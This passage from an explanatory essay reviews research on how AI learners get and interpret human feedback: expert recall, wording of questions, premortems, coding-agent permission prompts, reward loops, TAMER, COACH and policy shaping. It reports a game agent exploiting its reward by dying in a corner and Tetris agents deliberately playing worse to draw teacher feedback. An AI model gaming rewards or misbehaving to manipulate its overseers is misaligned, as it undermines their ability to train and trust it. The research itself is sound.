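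In the second study, the surgeons covered 44% of the list when they described the procedure from memory and 66% when an interviewer prompted them. A learner can therefore learn more from an expert by asking about particular moments, such as "Why did you stop there?", but a third of the list was still missing even with a trained interviewer. The questioning also took a lot of expert and analyst time. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of the colonoscopy took about 30 hours.

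A teacher who can't describe a skill may still be able to judge attempts at it. For example, a surgeon who can't explain how hard to push can probably tell a student when they are pushing too hard. For skills like this, a learner may get more from negative feedback on its attempts than from advice beforehand, if the first attempts can't hurt anyone.

### Hazards that never come to mind

Foresight is harder to test, because researchers would need a list of everything that could go wrong to compare with what the teacher mentions. Teachers may overlook a hazard because they have never encountered it, or because they have avoided it for so long that they no longer think about it. The second reason may explain why nobody mentioned chasms when explaining Mario.

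Reminders can help with the first problem. For *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers interviewed nine experts about coronary bypass operations, using video clips to prompt their memories. The interviews produced 43 pitfalls and 33 decision points. This shows that experts can name many hazards when they have something to react to, but the study doesn't show how many they would have named without the clips or how many they missed. Asking people to imagine that a failure has already happened is another kind of prompt.

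Prompting can't help a teacher recall a hazard they never encountered, but another teacher may have encountered it. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* calls for interviewing a group of experts, typically more than 15, about errors they have made or seen. If 10% of experts have encountered a certain hazard, 15 interviews have a 79% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% have, the chance is 14%. The real chances are probably lower, since experts who trained together have often seen the same things go wrong.

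A group of experts can still all miss the same hazard if their experience comes only from human learners. A cookery teacher has never had to tell a student to take the plastic wrapping off a pizza before baking it, but a robot may need to be told. Nobody had thought to guard against the Road Runner agent's trick of dying in a corner of the screen, either.

### Late, tired and inconsistent teachers

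Even when a teacher notices a mistake and can name it, the learner may receive the message late or distorted. Developers can measure these delays and distortions and correct for some of them.

When a learner keeps moving, as the car in Mountain Car did, a late "bad" can be applied to the wrong action. In *Human / AI Interaction Loop Training*, Navidi (2020) proposes storing the last few actions and dividing each piece of feedback among them by how likely the teacher was to mean each one. Suppose a robot acts twice a second and assigns 10% of the feedback to its current action and 50%, 30% and 10% to the previous three, starting with the most recent. If the teacher takes a second to object to a swerve, the swerve gets 30% of the blame and the harmless action after it gets 50%.

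The swerve should still receive the most blame over many such objections, as long as a different action follows it each time. But if the robot always brakes after it swerves, it will learn that braking is the mistake. Developers can reduce this error by showing each teacher a few planted mistakes, timing the responses and setting the weights to match. Navidi notes that the delay varies with the teacher and the task, so one setting won't suit everyone. The method has been tested only on two simple simulated control problems.

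Developers can measure inconsistency by giving the same case to two people, or to the same person twice. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the correlation between two people's ratings was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so one person's ratings accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the other's.

Combining several people's judgements removes some of this noise. In Jain and colleagues' first fact-checking experiment, accuracy rose from 75.1% for individual judgements to 80.6% for the most common judgement among five or six people. If five people were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The smaller gain suggests people tended to get the same sentences wrong.

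Majority voting can make shared mistakes more common. After the model was trained with RLHF, people accepted 65% of its wrong answers in one version of the reading task. If each evaluator had a 65% chance of accepting each wrong answer, a majority of three would accept 72% of the wrong answers.

Fatigue is easy to confuse with other changes. Developers could detect it by mixing cases with known answers into the start and end of a session and checking whether accuracy drops. Jain and colleagues found that raters improved between rounds of the experiment, but this provides little evidence about fatigue within a session. In those rounds, they analysed only each person's first 28 judgements to prevent fast raters from dominating, which also excluded many of the judgements most likely to suffer from tiredness. Boredom may also matter. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people doing tedious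 tasks used the AI's suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking them.

### What a little wrong advice costs

Researchers can measure how much these errors matter by simulating a teacher and controlling how often it is wrong. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) did this in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* with a simulated robot that had to wipe a table with a sponge and move a cup out of the way. The robot received a reward of 1 for finishing, −1 for an error that ended the attempt, and −0.01 for every other step. The simulated teacher, a program that had already learned the task, recommended an action on a quarter of the steps.

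When 80% of the teacher's recommendations were right, the robot did about as well as with no teacher, and when 95% were right, it did about as well as with perfect advice. Giving poor advice more often didn't make up for its quality, and at 75% accuracy, more frequent advice slightly reduced the robot's reward.

A small share of wrong advice lowers performance so much here because one wrong action can end the attempt. If an attempt takes 24 steps, the robot gets six recommendations. The chance that all six are right is 26% when 80% of recommendations are right, and 74% when 95% are. A robot that followed only a quarter of the recommendations did better when the advice was poor, since it could ignore some of the mistakes. It still gained a lot when the advice was perfect.

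Cruz and colleagues also found that the program that earned the most reward was not the best teacher. It earned that reward by nearly always taking the shorter of two routes through the task. It had never visited some states on the other route, so it had no useful advice for a robot that ended up there. A program with a lower score but more even experience of both routes taught the robot faster and to a higher standard. A human expert who always avoids trouble may have the same weakness, though the researchers knew of no study confirming this.

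The 80% figure comes from a simulated task with only 53 states, where wrong advice often ended an attempt at once, so it isn't a general threshold for human teachers. In a task where wrong advice does less harm, a learner might benefit from a teacher who is right much less often.

The errors in the simulated advice were also random, so a robot that returned to the same state would usually get better advice the next time. But people's mistakes are often systematic. A teacher who has forgotten a step will leave it out of every lesson, and one who is misled by a convincing argument will probably be misled by it again, so asking the same teacher twice won't help.

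## How wording and format change the answer

If a teacher consistently leaves something out, rewording the question may prompt them to include it. Most experiments on wording study people commenting on other people's work. They show what people tend to think of when another person asks for comments, but a program asking the same question may not get the same kind of answer.

### Feedback or advice

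Yoon, Blunden and colleagues (2019), in *Why asking for advice is more effective than asking for feedback*, describe an experiment in which researchers asked 200 people for either "feedback" or "advice" on a letter applying for a tutoring job. The people asked for feedback tended to write vague praise, while those asked for advice suggested 34% more areas for improvement and 56% more ways to improve.

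These are relative figures, so they don't show how long the lists were. An increase of 56% could take a group of a hundred people from 500 suggestions to 780, or from 50 to 78. In the second case, many people would still suggest nothing.

In a longer version of the article, republished by Pocket, the researchers report the same pattern among 194 employees who commented on a colleague's recent work and more than 70 executive students who evaluated their instructors. They think people associate feedback with school grades and annual reviews, so a request for feedback leads them to judge what has already happened, while a request for advice leads them to consider what the person could do next.

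A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. The researchers again asked for feedback on a job application, but told people to focus on helping the writer develop. The comments these people gave were as critical and actionable as those from people who gave advice. So a question doesn't need the word "advice" if it makes clear that the answer is for improving the next attempt.

Blunden, Kristal and colleagues later published a larger set of studies in *Management Science*, titled *Eliciting Advice Instead of Feedback Improves Developmental Input*. They ran a preregistered field experiment with 27,432 comments and two laboratory studies with 806 people. Requests for advice again drew more concrete and actionable comments, apparently because people thought more about the future. In a follow-up study, independent raters found the concrete comments more useful.

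The 2019 article also claimed that advice was more critical than feedback. The published paper's abstract claims only that advice is more concrete and actionable. A university news item, Kogod School of Business' *Professor Hayley Blunden Co-Authors an Article Published in Management Science*, still describes the responses as more critical, but it summarizes the paper and adds no evidence. The claim about concreteness is therefore much better supported than the claim about criticism. A comment can have one quality without the other. For example, "Add your tutoring experience" is concrete but not harsh.

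Raters' opinions also don't show whether anyone's work improved. A suggestion can be concrete, sound useful and still be wrong.

How a learner should word its question depends on what it needs to know. If it needs to know whether its last attempt was acceptable, it should ask for a verdict rather than suggestions, because a teacher asked for advice on a nearly perfect letter will probably still find something to change. If it already knows the attempt failed, a verdict adds little, and it should ask what to do next time.

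Advice may also suit people for a reason that doesn't apply to programs. In three studies of managers, *The future of feedback* (Gnepp, Klayman and colleagues, 2020) found that people who received mixed or negative feedback doubted its accuracy. Yoon and colleagues suggest that novices may do better to ask for feedback rather than advice, because specific criticism can discourage them. A program doesn't get discouraged, so it can ask for advice as soon as it starts learning.

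### A more demanding question

Asking for more detail can backfire. Burd, Bremner and colleagues (2021), in *Gender bias and performance feedback*, rewrote three questions in the annual reviews of 4,328 senior managers at a large British public organisation. They randomly assigned 25,485 reviewers to the old or the new wording and used a program to score how specific the comments were.

| Question about the manager | Original request | New request | Specificity | Left blank |
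|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main strengths | Up to three examples, and why they are strengths | Examples of how they relate to others and how they lead their team's objectives | Fell | 31.2% → 35.0% |
| Areas to develop | Up to three examples | Concrete examples of what they could do to develop | No significant change | 38.1% → 42.5% |
| Whether they are a good role model | How they demonstrate this | Specific examples, and actions to improve if needed | Rose | 34.7% → 38.7% |

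The new wording improved only the question that hadn't originally asked for examples. Burd and colleagues suggest that asking for "up to three examples" was already encouraging people to be specific. Replacing that with a request to cover two broad subjects may have removed the most useful part of the question. The request for "concrete examples" of how to develop may have been no stronger than the one it replaced.

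That second result is also some evidence against the idea that thinking about the future makes comments concrete, since the new wording asked directly about future actions. But the original question asked about areas to develop, so reviewers were probably already thinking about the future.

Each of the three questions got fewer answers under the new wording. Burd and colleagues infer that it made the task look like more work. For the question about development, 1,000 reviews would contain about 619 comments under the old wording and 575 under the new one, a fall of 7%, and the comments would be no more specific.

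Missing answers can also make a question look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 reviews contain 653 comments about whether the manager is a good role model, and 261 of these (40%) include a specific example. If a new wording leads 40 people who would have written something vague to leave no comment, the share rises to 43%, although the number of comments with a specific example is still 261. Developers comparing two versions of a question should therefore count useful answers per person asked as well as per answer received.

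How researchers measure specificity also matters. Burd and colleagues used a program trained on comments that people had rated for concreteness. In *A Concrete Example of Construct Construction in Natural Language*, Yeomans points out that many measures of concreteness compete, so researchers often have a lot of freedom in choosing one. Yeomans and three others worked on both the trial by Burd and colleagues and the paper by Blunden and colleagues, so the two aren't fully independent tests.

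Small changes in wording can affect ratings as well as comments. In the same reviews, some people rated managers on "being visible and approachable at all times" and others on "being accessible and approachable". Managers received higher ratings on the second version, perhaps because almost nobody is approachable at all times. If a chatbot's developers changed a survey question in a similar way, they could mistake the higher ratings for an improvement in the chatbot.

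### Asking people to explain a failure

A *premortem* is a direct way to ask people about hazards, unlike a request for advice or feedback. The people planning a project assume that it has already failed, then explain why. They could answer "Nothing much" if asked "What could go wrong?", but not if asked "It went wrong. Why?"

The research behind the premortem doesn't settle whether it improves decisions. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington studied how people explain events they imagine have already happened, and in 2010 Beth Veinott and colleagues tested how the premortem affects confidence in a plan. Better explanations could help people choose a better plan. Lower confidence could stop them from choosing a reckless one, though this helps only if the plan is worse than they thought.

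A longer list of hazards isn't necessarily better either. A teacher might normally name two real dangers and one imaginary one, but name four real dangers and eight imaginary ones in a premortem. A learner that avoids everything on the longer list is safe from two more dangers, but it also avoids seven more harmless things. This is worthwhile if the real dangers are severe, like chasms, and the imaginary ones are easy to walk around, like puddles.

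Here are three ways the agent at the chasm could ask for help. The predictions assume the teacher can see the chasm and knows the game.

| The agent's question | Likely answer | What researchers have tested | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you have any feedback on how I'm playing?" | "You're doing well so far." | People asked for feedback on another person's work wrote vaguer comments than people asked for advice. | A teacher will be just as vague with a program. |
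| "What advice would you give me for this edge?" | "Jump." | People asked for advice gave more concrete suggestions. | The suggestion will suit the agent's controls. The teacher may not mention the fatal action. |
| "Suppose I died at this edge. What did I do?" | "You walked forward." | Researchers have tested the effect of premortems on confidence in plans. | The question will draw out the fatal action more often than a request for advice. |

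The third question is the most promising way to get a warning, because the teacher can't answer it without naming a mistake. It may also bring out hazards that seem too obvious to mention. Nobody mentioned chasms when explaining Mario in free speech, but someone who has to explain how Mario died would have trouble leaving them out. An experiment with the same game could test this by asking half the teachers the usual question and half the premortem, then counting how many teachers mention chasms and how often their agents fall in.

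The wording also has to allow for more than one failure. The agent could have died by walking forward or by jumping too slowly. After the first answer, it could keep asking for other ways it might have died until the teacher runs out of ideas or begins to invent unlikely ones.

### Who asks, and about whom

A teacher may also change the answer to suit whoever will hear it. In 1999, Clifford Nass and colleagues reported that people rated a computer's performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating, which suggested that they were being polite to it. But later attempts to repeat the result failed, so developers shouldn't assume that politeness inflates every rating a program collects about itself.

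A developer could easily test whether politeness raises a chatbot's ratings by having the chatbot ask half its users for a rating and sending the other half a plain form from the company. If ratings are higher when the chatbot asks, politeness may be the reason, though users might also think that the company has more use for complaints. This test would be particularly useful for a chatbot that apologises and thanks people, because it behaves much more like a person than a desktop computer did in 1999.

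The evidence is clearer that criticism between people depends on who receives it. In the British reviews, comments about women contained more positive words than comments about men, even in answers about what the person should improve. Comments on women's development were also less specific and more hedged. For example, a reviewer might write "I think that Anna needs to improve" but "Andrew needs to improve".

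These differences in tone persisted when Burd and colleagues compared women and men with similar numerical ratings. But the ratings came from the same reviewers, so they aren't an independent measure of performance. If reviewers underrated women, a woman with the same score as a man may have performed better, and some of the extra praise would be deserved. Burd and colleagues instead favour the explanation that reviewers were protecting women from criticism, which could hold back the women's careers.

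The new wording didn't reduce the differences. A program could predict a manager's gender from the comments about equally well whichever version the reviewers had seen. A developer who gives a learner a name and a voice might change how people criticise it, and more careful wording might not undo the effect. This is a guess, since the reviews were about human managers.

### Showing the learner's guess

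A query can also show what the learner currently believes. If the agent asks "I was going to walk forward. Is that right?" instead of "What should I do?", the teacher learns what it would do without help and can correct any mistake.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, tested the value of such guesses with a learner that asked no questions. They had 87 people teach an animated character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring in the bin of the same shape. The teacher chose an object, and the program moved it into the correct bin. In the second of two rounds, the character first moved towards the bin it predicted was correct.

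The researchers used three kinds of learner. One started with no preference among the possible rules, one strongly favoured the nearest bin, and one couldn't use shape, so it could never learn the rule for the outer ring.

| Learner | Effect of showing its guess on what it learned | Effect on the teacher's estimate of its ability |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | No difference | More accurate |
| Favoured the nearest bin | Learned more | No clear change |
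| Couldn't use shape | Learned less | More accurate for the outer ring |

The guesses helped most when the learner had a mistaken belief that the teacher could correct. When the second learner kept moving towards the nearest bin for objects in the outer ring, teachers chose more of those objects. They did the same for the learner that couldn't use shape, and kept doing so for longer before they realised it would never learn. The extra examples probably made that learner worse because, without shape, they looked like exceptions to the nearest-bin rule that it could have learned.

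Every teacher did the round with guesses second, so practice may have affected the results. But practice alone doesn't easily explain why the second round went better with one learner and worse with another.

The results also depend on teachers understanding the signal. Huang and colleagues repeated the task with 17 students and a real robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected them to choose. They used only the learner that favoured the nearest bin, and didn't explain the movement. Nine students understood it. The others thought the robot was watching where the object came from, or nodding. The robot learned more in the second round from the nine who understood, but not from the rest. Hardly anyone noticed that the robot turned more slowly when it was less certain. A sentence such as "I'll look at the bin I expect you to choose" might have prevented most of the confusion.

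A displayed guess can also influence the answer. This experiment couldn't detect that effect because the teachers had learned the rules beforehand and the program put every object in the right bin whatever the character guessed. In an ordinary query, the teacher has to supply the answer and may accept the learner's guess, as people stuck to the AI's first suggestion in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

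The best time for a learner to show its guess probably depends on how hard the question is. If an agent plans to walk into a chasm that the teacher can see, showing the plan won't persuade the teacher that it is safe, and may prompt a warning that a neutral question would not. When the question is hard, such as whether a long legal contract contains a mistake, the learner would do better to get the teacher's answer first and then show where it disagrees.

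### Prompting people to comment more often

A learner could try to get more feedback without interrupting people by changing the instructions they receive or its own behaviour. Knox, Glass and colleagues tested both ideas in *How humans teach agents*, where students taught an agent to play Tetris. The agent used TAMER, the method from the museum experiment. After the agent placed each piece, the student could press one key to reward it or another to punish it.

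In the first experiment, 27 students knew they were teaching the agent, and 30 believed they were criticising a recording of an agent that was learning. The two groups gave feedback at similar rates, and their agents learned about equally well. For both measures, a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" over a standard range of alternatives by more than four to one. The researchers had thought teachers might stop commenting once the agent seemed good enough, while critics would keep going. Both groups gave more reward than punishment.

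The first group of students commented so often that Knox and colleagues changed the instructions for their second experiment. They replaced "If it has made a good move" with "If you feel it is necessary to reward it", and did the same for bad moves and punishment, and people commented less often. The researchers didn't randomly assign the two wordings, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed. But the wording plausibly had an effect, because the first version asks for a comment on every good or bad move, while the second lets people decide whether a comment is needed. The first wording is better for a learner that interprets silence as indifference, since under the second a teacher may ignore a bad move that seems too trivial to punish.

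In the second experiment, some agents deliberately played worse when their teacher stopped commenting. Each kept a running measure of how often the teacher had commented, with far more weight on the latest moves. If the teacher had commented on every move, the measure was 1. One move without a comment lowered it to 0.2, and a second in a row lowered it to 0.04. The lower the measure fell, the more likely the agent was to choose a move it rated mediocre or bad.

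In a second group, the agents misbehaved just as much, but at moments determined by another student's silences. Comparing the groups separated the effect of bad play itself from the effect of responding to silence with bad play. In a third group, the agents always chose the move they rated highest.

The evidence only weakly supports Knox and colleagues' conclusion that misbehaviour increases feedback, which Li and colleagues later repeated. Among all the students, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they commented. A difference appeared only when Knox and colleagues left out the less successful teachers and everyone matched with them, which reduced the sample to 36 people. Even then, the group whose agents responded to silence commented more often than the group with well-behaved agents, but the difference fell short of the usual standard for significance (p < 0.1).

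Looking at this smaller group was partly justified. If an agent has learned almost nothing, its preferred move may be no better than its worst, so the teacher can't see any misbehaviour. But the researchers chose the cutoff after seeing how well the agents had done. The result justifies another experiment, but it only weakly supports the idea that teachers fall silent because they are satisfied.

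The misbehaving agents also learned less in the full sample. Knox and colleagues suggest that bad moves drew feedback about which poor move was worst, but the agent needed to know which good move was best. Teachers may also have become frustrated. The method would make no sense for an agent near a real hazard, because the agent would have to do something dangerous to find out whether anyone was watching, when it could ask instead.

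### Who decides when to ask

A robot can ask whenever it has a question, or wait until the teacher invites one. In the toy lessons with Simon, both approaches did far better than never asking, but the difference between them could be due to chance. The same 24 people taught in every condition, and results under the two approaches differed for only four of them, all of whom did better when Simon asked at every turn. If the two approaches were equally good, four differences would all favor the same approach about one time in eight.

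A robot may therefore lose little by waiting for the teacher to invite its questions. Waiting also leaves the teacher in charge. Huang and colleagues note that people can become frustrated and disengaged when a robot's questions take control of the lesson from them. Cakmak calls this the balance-of-control problem and lists three others: people may not understand the question, may not comply with it, or may give a wrong answer. An invitation helps mainly with the balance of control, since a confusing question is still confusing when the teacher has asked for it.

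Waiting for an invitation is a bad rule for urgent questions. An agent that reaches a chasm may have to act before the teacher says "Any questions?" A sensible compromise would be to let it interrupt when an action might be irreversible and keep its other questions for an invitation. None of the conditions in Simon's experiment tested this, because a toy with the wrong roof is harmless.

### When the answer is almost always yes

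Coding agents often interrupt to ask for permission. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users often turn these prompts off, but a user who leaves them on can end up approving everything by hand. If nearly every request is harmless, reading each one carefully takes effort and almost always ends in approval.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether this has happened. Suppose an agent asks permission to run 1,000 commands, of which 20 would do damage. An attentive user rejects 18 of the harmful commands and, out of caution, 10 of the safe ones. An inattentive user who rejects 28 commands at random has the same approval rate.

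| | Attentive user | Inattentive user, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Commands approved | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Harmful commands approved | 2 of 20 | About 19 of 20 |
| Chance that an approved command is harmful | 0.2% | 2% |

Before the user answers, the chance that a command is harmful is 2%. Approval from the attentive user reduces it to 0.2%. Approval from the inattentive user leaves it at 2%, so the agent learns nothing about the command. If the agent treats every approval as evidence that the action was safe, it will wrongly learn that about 19 harmful commands were safe.

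Even a perfect answer gives the agent little information here, because the agent can already predict it. By the same measure as for the robot and its plates, an answer that was always right would provide 0.14 bits on average, and the attentive user's answer provides 0.09. The attentive user's effort is still worthwhile, because those answers stop 18 commands that could have deleted someone's work.

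Designers can make each question more informative by having the agent ask fewer. If they can identify 900 of the safe commands in advance, such as those that only read a file in the project, the agent can run these without asking. The remaining 100 requests include all 20 harmful commands. A perfect answer to each would then provide 0.72 bits, about five times as much as before, and the user would have a reason to expect some dangerous requests. But if the designers wrongly put a harmful command on the safe list, the agent will run it without giving the user a chance to reject it.

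The wording of the request could help too. "Allow this command?" invites a quick yes, while "This will permanently delete 214 photos. Delete them?" makes the consequence hard to miss. That should matter most for requests that look routine. But if every request carries a dramatic warning, users will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

Developers could check whether users still read requests by occasionally inserting one that looks harmful but does nothing when approved. A user who approves nine out of ten of these isn't providing much protection, whatever their overall approval rate. The tests would have to be rare and resemble real requests, because users who can recognise them may pay attention only to them.

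## How the learner interprets praise, criticism and silence

An agent that takes every approval as proof of safety misreads a user who approves requests without checking them. Learners can misread praise and criticism too. When a teacher says "good", the learner could treat it as a reward to collect as often as possible, as a comment on how its behaviour has changed, or as evidence that it chose the right action. These interpretations lead to different behaviour and give silence different meanings.

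### Walking in circles for praise

The simplest approach is to use the teacher's feedback as the reward in Q-learning. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people's feedback suits this kind of learner. Participants taught a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog started in the bottom left corner and had to walk up twice and right twice to reach a house, staying out of a garden that filled the other four tiles.

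Suppose a teacher gives +0.5 for each correct step along the path, +1 for entering the house and nothing for a step back. The direct route earns 2.5 in four steps. If a day lasts up to ten steps, the dog can earn 4 by going back and forth three times before it enters. With no limit on steps, a dog that cares enough about future rewards never goes in. Ho and colleagues call this a *positive reward cycle*, a loop that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain. The teacher can break the loop by punishing the step back enough to cancel the praise, or by no longer praising the intermediate steps.

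In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats). Feedback from 36 of them contained at least one loop. The researchers counted a loop through the garden only if the participant's own answers about what dogs prefer implied that a dog would find it worthwhile. In the largest loop, the dog walked up the path and returned to the start through the garden, for an average profit of 1.20.

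The teachers didn't all create loops in the same way. Fifteen mostly praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, so it could collect praise by pacing up and down.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people use praise and scolding to communicate but use physical feedback, such as biscuits and shocks, as incentives. They gave 40 people a purely physical scale and another 40 a purely verbal one. The feedback contained loops for 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group. *Punishment*, a follow-up by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, reports that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval but causes the recipient no loss to work as well as one that causes a loss.

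People who rate isolated moves can't see a dog exploit their praise, so the researchers also had people teach programs that learned from the feedback. In three experiments with 180 participants each, some people taught programs that maximised feedback, and others taught programs that used it to infer which route the teacher wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but people taught the whole task much more reliably to the programs that inferred the route. The programs that maximised feedback could also learn the whole task, since a simulated teacher eventually taught it to all of them by rewarding them only for reaching the house and punishing wrong moves.

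The human teachers apparently didn't adapt to a reward-maximising learner. Ho's earlier thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, had suggested that some of them noticed the dog chasing rewards and praised intermediate steps less. But that analysis included only teachers whose dog had completed the task perfectly at least once, which favours people who happened to cut their praise. When Ho and colleagues compared all the teachers, those with a reward-maximising learner didn't reduce their praise any more than the others.

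Teachers did give less praise as the dog improved. In another experiment, after a dog had followed the route perfectly for seven days, the average net reward from the largest loop fell to 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. This decline is little help to a learner that maximises praise, because the loops may stop it from reaching that stage.

### Predicting the teacher's feedback

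TAMER, the method behind the museum's Mario agents, avoids these loops. In the version described in Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, the learner compares only the feedback it predicts for each possible next action and ignores praise that might follow later. If forward steps earn +0.5 and backward steps earn nothing, the dog walks forward at every tile and reaches the house. But if the teacher praises steps in both directions equally, the dog has no reason to choose forward.

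TAMER has trouble when praise becomes weaker. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues used it to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still, which the program added together. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

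Suppose earlier rewards had raised the prediction to 5 for staying and 3.5 for moving forward. A single reward of 1 for staying then lowers the prediction for staying to 3, halfway between 5 and 1, and moving forward ranks first. The lower number is a reasonable forecast of the teacher's behaviour, because the teacher did give less praise, but it is a bad guide to what the teacher wants. Teachers often praise an action less once the learner has mastered it, so a learner that predicts praise can come to undervalue the actions it does best.

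### Comments on the current policy

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people judge an action against what the learner usually does. The mathematical form of this comparison is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average value of the learner's current policy in that state. Suppose that at the chasm, jumping has a value of +10, standing still −1 and walking forward −100. The feedback for the same action then depends on the learner's current policy.

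| What the agent nearly always does | Average value | Advantage of standing still | Advantage of jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks forward | −100 | +99 | +110 |
| Jumps | +10 | −11 | 0 |

A teacher who follows this pattern praises the first agent for standing still, because that is a big improvement on dying. The teacher criticises the second agent for standing still and says nothing when it jumps.

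To test whether people behave this way, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to cross a field quickly without stepping on certain cells. Every dog took the same safe but slow detour on its last run, but its behaviour on the two runs before that varied between participants. Participants rated the first step of the last run on a scale from −50 to +50.

| The dog's two earlier runs | Average rating of the same step |
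|---|---|
| Straight through the forbidden cells | +9.8 |
| The same detour | −18.3 |
| The shortest safe route | −10.8 |

The first row differs significantly from the other two, so the learner's past behaviour affected the feedback. The second row doesn't fit the advantage formula, which gives a score of zero to a dog that repeats its usual behaviour. The participants in that row seem to have punished the dog for failing to improve.

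The learning method built on this idea is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It changes the policy directly, without a model of the teacher's ratings:

change in θ = α f ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy π, α is the learning rate and f is the feedback. The last term is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, criticism moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it where it is.

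Suppose the agent at the chasm has a score for each of its four actions and turns these scores into probabilities with the exponential formula used earlier for comparisons. Each action starts at 25%. If α is 1, one "good" after a jump raises the probability of jumping to 48%. One "bad" after walking forward instead lowers the probability of walking forward to 11% and raises the other three to 30% each.

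Because any praise strengthens an action, one weak reward can't make the robot unlearn its response to the ball. In tests on the same robot, COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three that didn't involve combining earlier lessons.

One of the other two lessons was to approach the cylinder. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a reward of +4. COACH keeps a fading record of recent decisions, so feedback also applies to earlier ones. With the settings in this test, the effect of an ordinary +1 or −1 on a decision halved for every half second that had passed since the robot made it. For the +4, the effect halved only about every four minutes, so the reward strengthened the whole approach. The trainer had no punishment that reached back as far.

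The comparison was informal, and the trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how to get the best out of the method, so an ordinary user might do worse. Timing also has to suit the task. The robot linked feedback to what it had done 0.2 seconds earlier, while a later version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used a delay of just over a second.

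MacGlashan and colleagues argue that COACH reaches a policy that no small change can improve if the feedback matches the advantage. But in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can perform poorly even with advantage feedback, as well as with feedback about rewards or the policy. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with all three types. E-COACH is therefore a safer choice when the teacher's habits are unknown, though the feedback of people who punish a dog for not improving may not exactly match any of the three.

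### Evidence about which action is right

In *policy shaping*, which Shane Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, feedback is evidence from a witness who is sometimes wrong. Let C be the probability that the teacher judges an action correctly, and let D be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action in a given state. If the action had an even chance of being right to begin with, then

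P(action is right) = C^D / ( C^D + (1 − C)^D )

With C = 0.8 and two approvals, the probability that the action is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. With two disapprovals, it is 6%. If C is 0.5, the teacher is guessing, and the probability is 50% whatever they say. If C is below 0.5, the learner treats praise as a reason to avoid the action.

The learner then multiplies this probability by the one based on its own experience, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the agent at the chasm has no experience and rates its four actions equally. The teacher has approved of jumping twice and disapproved of walking forward twice. The agent now jumps 47% of the time, chooses each of the other two actions 25% of the time, and still walks forward 3% of the time, because the teacher's disapproval isn't a prohibition.

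The learner counts a mild "good" and an enthusiastic one equally, as one approval, so weak praise causes no trouble. It also doesn't repeat actions in a loop to collect approvals, because its rewards still come from the environment.

The formula has two weaknesses. It uses only the difference between approvals and disapprovals, so 12 approvals and 10 disapprovals count the same as two approvals and none. A teacher who contradicts themselves that often is probably not right 80% of the time, and the learner should lower its estimate of C. The formula also assumes that judgements are independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues point out in *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* that a person who misjudges an action once is likely to misjudge it again. If a teacher with C = 0.8 makes the same mistake ten times, the learner will calculate odds of about a million to one in favour of the wrong conclusion.

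### What silence means

None of these examples counted silence as evidence. But if a teacher usually praises good moves, a move that gets no praise was probably bad. Robert Loftin and colleagues built this reasoning into a learner in 2014. They described teachers by how often they say nothing after a right action and how often they say nothing after a wrong one. The learner can then apply Bayes' rule:

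P(right | silence) = P(right) × P(silence | right) / P(silence)

In the table, the action has a 50% chance of being right before the teacher responds.

| Teacher's strategy | Silent after right actions | Silent after wrong actions | Chance that the action was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Mostly criticises | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Does both equally | 50% | 50% | 50% |
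| Rarely comments | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The learner interprets the first teacher's silence as criticism and the second's as approval. Silence from either of the others gives the learner no information. Repeated silence is stronger evidence, so if the first teacher is silent twice after the same action, the chance that the action was right falls to about 5%.

A learner rarely knows its teacher's strategy in advance. According to Ho's summary, the program by Loftin and colleagues learned how the teacher communicated while it learned the task. It could do this because explicit comments make it clear whether some actions are right. If a teacher has praised jumping several times and never criticised it, jumping is probably right. If the teacher then stays silent after eight of the next ten jumps, the learner can infer that this teacher often stays silent after right actions.

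In user studies, Loftin and colleagues found that people used a variety of strategies for giving feedback. They also found that their own learners learned a simple task faster than programs that treated feedback as numbers. Interpreting silence is most useful when comments are scarce, because a learner that ignores silence has almost nothing to learn from in that case.

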